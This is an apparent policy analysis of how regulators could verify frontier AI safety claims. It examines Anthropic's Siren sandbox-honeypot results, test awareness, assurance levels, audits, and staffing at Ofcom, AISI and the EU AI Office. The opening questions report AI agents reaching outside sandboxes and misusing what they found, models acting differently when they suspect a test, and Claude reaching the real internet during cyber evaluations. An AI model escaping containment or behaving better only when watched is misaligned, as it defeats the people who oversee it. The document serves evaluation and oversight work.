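1. What did Anthropic count? 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, sets out three measures in Siren: reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable authorisation. The newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but committed the last and most serious breach in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), quoting Wired, gives the lower range as how often they "fell for the honeypot", which a reader could easily take for the rate of escape. The 3.1% is a rate of use, so it doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 got out.

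2. Did both models face the same scenarios? In Siren they did. If Anthropic had changed the scenarios in the other evaluation between the two models, the comparison would be worth little.

3. Could the difference be luck? With 1,800 independent scenarios, the margins of error are about 0.8 percentage points for Mythos 5.2 and 2.3 for Mythos 5. Many scenarios may be variations on the same few environments, which would make the true margins wider, but even 100 independent scenarios would be enough to rule out chance.

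4. Why compare it with Mythos 5? Mythos 5.1 came in between, and in Siren the rate of serious misuse had already fallen from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% in the larger evaluation, which is statistically indistinguishable from 3.1%.

5. Had Anthropic trained the model on similar situations? Oscar O'Rahilly told Wired that newer models had received extra training against breaking rules in agent tasks, which could be a driving factor in the improvement. That is a legitimate way to make a model safer. But if the training exercises closely resembled the test, the score may overstate how well the model behaves elsewhere.

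6. Did the model suspect a test? cheema points out that Anthropic's 43% figure for test awareness in its audits of Mythos 5.2 counts only transcripts in which the awareness shaped a choice, so the model may have noticed in many more. O'Rahilly said other experiments suggest that Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If so, the test would overstate the danger, but a reader would need to see those experiments.

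7. What were the instructions? Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings about failure changed the rate of reaching outside in Siren by six points at most. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. A developer could therefore halve its published rate, or double it, by editing a few sentences.

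8. Which safeguards were on? Anthropic ran Siren without the protections in its released products. When it added clear rules, a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each action, the models reached outside in no more than 3.7% of scenarios. Users who leave out those protections can't rely on that figure.

This evidence supports the conclusion that Mythos 5.2 is much less likely than Mythos 5 to take what it finds outside a sandbox under these conditions. It doesn't show that the danger in real use has fallen by 92%, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting and nobody knows how often real work resembles them. A model that behaves well in one test also may not do so in another. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in only 0.3% of AISI's simulated scenarios, but misused outside material in 12.7% of Siren's.

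An experienced content regulator could ask the first four questions today. A reader could ask the others from a checklist, but would struggle to judge the answers without some knowledge of how developers train models and set up agents.

### Four levels of assurance

How confident a reader can be also depends on what an independent party has checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to make this explicit.

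AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and is recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI. At this level, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and mostly reaches conclusions about one system. The work calls for a competent model evaluator who can test the system and judge whether the company's own tests were sound.

At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. The audit team has to interview staff, read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, and find out whether the people who approved it had seen the bad results. Investigators from a content regulator would be useful for this work, alongside evaluators and information security specialists.

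At AAL-3, the auditor takes even fewer of the company's assumptions for granted, across all its relevant systems, processes and risks. That would mean working from raw records of training runs and computer use, and employing engineers who could tell if something was missing from them.

At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusions. A company might, for example, submit one model for testing and serve another, or train a model on computers it had not declared. Catching this would take specialists in hardware and cryptography who could prove whether the tested model was the one being served and account for how the company's chips had been used. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and call for research and pilot projects.

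Under the proposal, an auditor's access would depend on the level of assurance the audit is meant to provide. Where necessary, it would extend to the model's internal workings, its training, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. Companies could protect secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site. Auditors would choose their own metrics, unlike BDO, which tested X against benchmarks that X had written. Each conclusion would lapse once its assumptions were no longer true, for instance after a change to the model.

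The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Content regulators already know a great deal about these social harms. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test models, such as METR, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to want the safeguards it suggests for auditors' independence, including disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

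### Checking the process or repeating the test

Some regulators would be content to check a developer's process: whether it set its thresholds in advance, tested the right version, consulted outsiders and acted on what it found. There is a good case for this, since financial auditors don't repeat every transaction and a government can't repeat a $1.9 million laboratory trial for each new model. A reader with only the document can see many of the weaknesses described above, such as the missing biology threshold and the two descriptions of Mythos 5.1's safeguards.

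The opposing view is that a reader who can't rerun a test has to take the developer's word for the result, which can be wrong even when the developer is honest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet during cyber evaluations, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The July disclosure had honestly described a sensible method but given the wrong total. SecureBio discovered that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one dangerous kind of request, and it did so by running the model rather than reading about it.

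So checking the process is necessary, but the results on which a release depends need more than that. The five samples that the Code requires are a start, but they are too few to audit the grading. If a developer had wrongly marked one transcript in ten as harmless, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five contained a mistake. With 59 samples, as in the audit of replies to notices, the chance falls to 0.2%. The AI Office can ask for that many, but it then needs someone who can read an agent's transcript and recognise a breach.

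Repeating a small part of a test can also be enough to check a large difference between models. If an evaluator ran 50 of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios chosen at random, a model with a true rate of 3.1% would take outside material in one or two of them, and a model with a rate of 39% would do so in about 20. Telling 3.1% from 3.3% reliably would take roughly 120,000 scenarios per model, which isn't worth attempting. The evaluator would need the scenarios, the right version of the model and a secure place to run it, and would have to work out whether any mismatch with the reported results came from the model or from a mistake in the setup.

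An official will still be unable to verify some claims, such as what a company says it left out of its training data two years ago. The official can record these as the company's statements without concluding whether they are true, as FTI Consulting did with X's records.

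## Hiring the experts in Britain and the EU

Officials can question a developer's safety documents only if someone on their staff can recognize a good answer. A government can hire people with this expertise, borrow them from another public body, use contractors, or train its existing staff. In 2026, British politicians argued over who should oversee frontier AI, and each proposal depended on at least one of these methods working.

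### How many AI experts Ofcom has

In October 2023, a day before the Online Safety Bill was due to become law, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, whether it was equipped to regulate AI. Dawes said that it broadly was. About 50 of Ofcom's 1,350 staff worked on data science and machine learning. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, thought this was quite a small number. Dawes replied that it was enough for now, but that Ofcom would need more money if the government asked it to do more on AI.

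Ofcom has published several staff figures since then, and they count different groups of people.

| Date | Group | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| October 2023 | Data science and machine learning | about 50 |
| 2025 | AI experts | about 60 |
| November 2025 | Online Safety Group | 283 |
| March 2026 | All staff (full-time equivalent) | 1,676 |
| July 2026 | Data scientists and data analysts | 27 |

Ofcom's AI strategy for 2025/26 has the figure most comparable to the 2023 one, about 60 AI experts among more than 100 technology experts. Ofcom had about 1,600 staff by then, so AI experts made up 3.7% of the workforce, the same share as in 2023. The much lower number for July 2026 comes from Ofcom's *Staff in data science and data analytics roles* (2026), a reply to a question about staff with "data" in their job titles. That would leave out a machine-learning adviser, so the lower number doesn't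 show that Ofcom has lost half its experts.

The teams working on online safety have grown much faster. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ofcom* (2025) gives 189 full-time equivalent posts in the Online Safety Group in 2023/24, and Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025) gives 283 people in November 2025, about 50% more. Lawyers and researchers in other parts of Ofcom also work on online safety. According to Ofcom's latest accounts, spending on online safety rose by 24% to £88.8 million in the year to March 2026. Ofcom can evidently recruit quickly when Parliament gives it a new duty and the money to carry it out. It has had no duty of this kind for frontier models, and its AI expertise has grown only as fast as the organisation as a whole.

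### What those experts know

Some of Ofcom's experts have built AI tools. The examples in its 2025/26 strategy are software that estimates ages from faces, an app that checks whether speech is harmful to people with protected characteristics, and a program that adds invisible watermarks to images. People who can build these know a good deal about machine learning, but all three tools deal with content or age checks.

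This matches the three AI risks that Ofcom named in the same strategy as most relevant to its work: synthetic media, personalisation, and the security and resilience of networks. Ofcom did not include biological weapons or loss of control over a model, because no industry it regulates is responsible for either.

Ofcom has also published a discussion paper on red-teaming for generative AI, so its staff have studied one of the main methods of frontier evaluation. They approached it as a way to find harmful content.

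In December 2025, Ofcom advertised for a *Senior AI/ML Technology Advisor*. Applicants needed practical and theoretical expertise in at least one field such as computer vision, reinforcement learning or AI agents, knowledge of how to assess AI systems for safety and robustness, and familiarity with programming languages such as Python. A background in online safety was desirable but not required. When Ofcom needs someone who understands models, it is therefore willing to hire a machine-learning specialist and teach them about online safety, which is probably quicker than teaching machine learning to an online-safety specialist.

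Much of the job is explaining AI. The adviser would tell policy and enforcement staff whether a proposed rule was technically feasible, and build demonstrations to show non-technical colleagues how models work. They would also lead experiments and contribute to audits of algorithms. A good frontier evaluator could do the job, and someone who had done it well would be a strong candidate for an evaluation team. But the advertised requirements don't include experience of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, or knowledge of biology or hacking.

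### Ofcom's pay and contractors

Ofcom spent £124.4 million on salaries and benefits in 2025/26, or about £75,000 for each full-time equivalent employee. The total includes fees for board members, so the average salary is lower. Ofcom withheld the salaries of its data staff on privacy grounds.

Ofcom's staff turnover was 7.6%, lower than in previous years. The rate for AI experts could be quite different, since AI companies have more use for them than for specialists in postal regulation. Ofcom (2026) says in its 2026/27 AI strategy that it attracts and keeps technical experts by letting them work directly with new technology on real regulatory problems, alongside lawyers and policy staff.

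Ofcom has also relied on temporary workers, spending £4.2 million on temporary staff and recruitment in 2024/25, when it was short of some online safety skills, and £2.9 million the following year. Temporary hiring can work well when the shortage is brief and plenty of people have the skill. It would be a riskier way to find biologists who can design an uplift study, because there are few of them and a regulator would need them for every new model.

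Ofcom's research budget reflects the same priorities. In 2025/26 it spent £9.1 million on audience and consumer research but less than £0.5 million on technological research and projects to use the radio spectrum more efficiently. Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, roughly three times the smaller budget. This comparison slightly understates Ofcom's technical spending, since the accounts record the salaries of its own technical researchers elsewhere. Still, funding one such trial would be a large change for Ofcom.

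### Ofcom's watermark experiment

Ofcom does much of its own testing in its Online Safety Technology Lab, where staff can start an experiment quickly when a policy question comes up. One experiment concerned watermarks, hidden patterns that an AI company can add to the images its model makes so that software can later recognise them. Dawes told MPs in 2023 that a small team in Manchester was looking at watermarks as a possible defence against deepfakes. Ofcom's staff later tested how far they could remove common types of watermark from images, and published the findings in a discussion paper, *The Attribution Toolkit*.

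To see what such a test measures, suppose a simplified watermark hides a string of 32 bits (ones and zeros) in an image. The detector reads 32 bits from an image and compares them with the watermark's string. An image without a watermark will match each bit about half the time by chance, so the detector needs a threshold. If it requires at least 27 matches, it will wrongly flag about one unmarked image in 18,000.

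Someone who wants to hide an image's origin might crop it, compress it or add a little noise. If the edit flips each bit with a probability of 10%, the detector recognises about 91% of the marked images. If the probability is 25%, it recognises only about 15%. A lower threshold would catch more of the damaged marks but also flag more unmarked images. Age checks and content filters involve a similar trade-off.

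Ofcom concluded that watermarks could be improved, for instance by making them harder to tamper with. It used its wider research on deepfakes to compare ways of preventing fake adverts, and drew on that comparison for a draft code of practice on fraudulent advertising.

This is technical work, and its habits are useful in frontier evaluation. Testers have to think like attackers, try more than one method and report how often each succeeds. But watermarks are much easier to test than a model's dangerous abilities. Testers know which images they marked, so they can tell immediately whether the detector is right. They can also publish their methods with little risk, and they don't need access to an unreleased product.

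### The AI Security Institute

AISI hires for a narrower purpose than Ofcom. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. In 2025, AISI advertised jobs for research scientists and engineers at between about £65,000 and £145,000, much of it as an allowance for technical skills on top of a civil service salary. The top of that range is nearly double Ofcom's average.

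AISI can also recruit faster than most of government. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a pilot of "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring while keeping the usual standards for interviews and oversight. GovInsider says other public bodies would need to make more effort to repeat this success. AISI's record shows that one well-known institute can attract these people, but Ofcom, a new regulator and AISI may not be able to do so all at once, since they would be competing for many of the same candidates.

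Keeping experts is as important as hiring them, especially in small teams. If an agency has two specialists in biological weapons and each has a 25% chance of leaving in a given year, there is about a 44% chance that at least one leaves and about a 6% chance that both do. At Ofcom's overall turnover rate, these chances would be about 15% and 0.6%. If one specialist left, the agency would have nobody to check the other's judgement, and it would probably take months to find a replacement.

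AISI's access to unreleased models may help it keep staff. A researcher who could earn more at an AI company might accept a lower salary to test several companies' best models before the public sees them. But AISI has no legal power to demand these models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access has been under threat. If companies stopped cooperating, AISI could lose its evidence and some of its appeal to recruits.

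### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, by contrast, put its experts inside an organisation that also enforces the law. When it launched the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. That total is not comparable with the number of technical staff at AISI, because the office both regulates AI and promotes its use, and only one of its five original units dealt with AI safety.

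The office also pays for outside expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to provide technical help with risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That would pay for substantial work on threat models and automated tests, but only about five laboratory trials like Active Site's. Running two trials a year, as METR suggests, would use up the money in less than three years, even if the office spent it on nothing else.

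The EU's Code of Practice eases this shortage by making developers supply most of the evidence. The AI Office needs people who can read a model report and tell when to ask for more than the minimum five samples. It needs fewer people who can build a test from scratch, but it still needs some, because contractors as well as developers can deliver flawed evaluations.

### Relying on existing regulators

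In 2023 the British government's policy was to have existing regulators deal with AI in their own industries rather than create an AI regulator. By the autumn of 2026, ministers had not committed to replacing that policy. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to a Commons committee that the government was examining how existing institutions needed to respond and was considering the full range of possible interventions.

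This policy assumes that existing regulators can hire or train the experts they need. Dawes argued in 2023 that regulators had capabilities the government could build on. The growth of Ofcom's online safety teams supports this. Ofcom also knows its industries, which helps when it has to apply a test result to a phone company's network.

But Ofcom's 60 or so AI experts already have other work. They advise on online safety, telecoms and broadcasting, and in June 2026 Ofcom was preparing for new responsibilities over chatbots and data centres. If a minister asked them to check frontier models as well, it would take them away from that work unless the Treasury paid for more staff. Outside online safety, Ofcom had worked for years under a budget cap that did not rise with inflation, and Dawes told MPs that this would create real constraints at some point.

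Ofcom is also training existing staff. It has a programme to improve data literacy across the organisation. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together Ofcom and three other regulators, plans to help all four develop specialist skills. Staff also gain experience by using AI in their work. For example, Ofcom began using an AI translator to handle complaints about foreign-language broadcasts, which freed the equivalent of seven full-time staff for other priorities.

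This training will help more people notice when a company's explanation makes no sense. It won't teach a broadcasting specialist to run a cyber range, and Ofcom doesn't suggest that it will. Training works best for people who already have most of the skills, such as a data scientist who has tested detection software and needs to learn how to evaluate agents.

Some dangers also don't belong to any industry. A model that helps someone make a virus might run on an ordinary cloud service, and the person might never post anything on social media. Regulators who look only at how their own industries use AI could each reasonably conclude that another regulator was responsible for the danger.

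According to Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer in a June 2026 Lords debate wanted companies to take on some of the oversight, and called for the government's AI principles to have a statutory footing and for "AI responsible officers across business". These officers could make sure that a firm follows the rules for the AI it uses, much as a data protection officer does for personal information. But they would also need training, and most would work for companies that buy models rather than build them, so they could not tell a regulator what an unreleased model can do.

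### Keeping the institute separate from the regulator

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which predates the 2026 debate, argues that AISI should become an independent technical body but not a regulator. AISI would develop the science of evaluation, promote international standards for safety testing, and support outside assessments of models and developers. Any public body that enforced rules on frontier AI would then have to rely on AISI's expertise.

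Ofcom already does this on a small scale. Its 2026/27 strategy relies on AISI's finding that models could complete expert-level cyber tasks by 2025, up from apprentice-level tasks in 2023. Ofcom and AISI exchange knowledge on AI safety and worked together on the letter to communications providers about Mythos.

Borrowing expertise from AISI gets harder if a regulator wants to punish a company. Suppose AISI finds a serious fault in a model that its developer shared voluntarily. If AISI passes the finding to the regulator, other developers have a reason to share less. If AISI keeps the finding to itself, the regulator has to obtain its own evidence and employ people who can interpret it. Rules on what AISI may pass on could protect ordinary research while allowing AISI to report urgent dangers, but the regulator would still need some evaluators of its own.

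A legal power to demand access to models would reduce this problem, because developers could no longer refuse. They could still cooperate grudgingly, for instance by answering only the exact question asked. Evaluators often learn the most from informal conversations with a developer's engineers, which are hard to compel by law.

Ofcom and AISI could also share skills through secondments, in which staff work temporarily for another organisation. Twelve Ofcom employees were on secondment elsewhere in 2025/26, up from nine the year before. An Ofcom data scientist could learn a great deal about testing agents in a year at AISI, and an AISI researcher could learn at Ofcom what kind of evidence survives a legal challenge. However, both organisations have so few experts that each would find it hard to spare them.

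### Two committees, two kinds of expert

Two parliamentary committees called for new law within about two months of each other, but the dangers that concerned them require different experts.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, calls for an AI Bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI, and strong penalties for organisations that damage human rights. It concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. Its examples include deepfake sexual images, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

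Britain has many people who could staff a regulator for these problems. Data protection lawyers understand the privacy questions, content regulators already investigate deepfakes, and an examiner who has compared an age check's error rates across groups could do the same for software that profiles prisoners. The committee's proposal is therefore realistic in assuming that the new body could hire people with these fairly common skills. But a regulator staffed this way would be no better prepared than Ofcom to judge a weapons evaluation.

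The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, deals with frontier AI more directly. The committee praises AISI's expertise but points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. It wants the government to protect and strengthen AISI's access to models and talent. It also identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements that would take a wide range of skills to fill.

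| Gap | Main skills needed to fill it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and thresholds | Risk analysis, knowledge of each threat |
| No legal power to obtain models | Law, and enough engineering to ask for the right version |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Model evaluation |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Information security |
| No required evidence of safety before release | Reading and checking evaluations |
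| No compulsory reporting of incidents | Investigation and record-keeping |
| No power to restrict or stop a release | Law, with technical evidence |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Testing whether users can remove protections |
| Weak liability and redress | Law and complaints handling |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Interviewing and protecting sources |

Content regulators could fill several of these posts immediately. An Ofcom official who has chased platforms for overdue records could run an incident reporting scheme, with an engineer to judge how serious each incident was. Verifying safety claims and checking models that anyone can download would need specialists like those at AISI. The committee's plan therefore assumes that Britain can hire enough of these scarce specialists to check companies' claims without weakening AISI, which already employs many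 of them.

The committee accepts that skills are a problem. It writes that the government cannot manage AI safety without assembling the right people and must keep refreshing its capabilities. An expert who stopped working with new models would soon be out of date, so hiring once would not be enough.

Ofcom's history suggests how long a new regulator might take. Ofcom had about 350 people working on online safety before its law passed in October 2023, but 2025/26 was the first year in which it held full powers. The gap was at least about 18 months, even though Ofcom already had offices, lawyers and a payroll. If models' cyber capabilities keep doubling every 4.7 months, they will grow about fourteenfold in that time. Tests that a new regulator designed at the start of that period would probably be too easy by the end.

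### Buying independent checks

The business committee also thinks that Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and vouching for them. A strong private industry would let the government buy skills it couldn't hire, and let evaluators earn commercial salaries while doing work that served the public.

The evidence for this is mixed. The company that ran Australia's age-check trial had earlier worked for Ofcom, so a regulator can help a useful industry grow. But many vendors of age checks need certificates, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an assurance firm that lost one of them as a client could lose much of its income. The audits of X and Google also showed that buyers need to specify the work carefully, since auditors paid by the companies used very different standards.

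A public body could avoid part of this problem by choosing and paying the evaluators itself, as the AI Office planned to do with its contracts. It would still have to compare bids, decide how much elicitation to require, and judge whether a negative result meant that the model was safe or that the contractor had stopped too early. A few experienced evaluators could do this for many contracts, so contracting out is sensible for a body with a small technical team. A body with no evaluators of its own would have to choose contractors by reputation and trust their conclusions.
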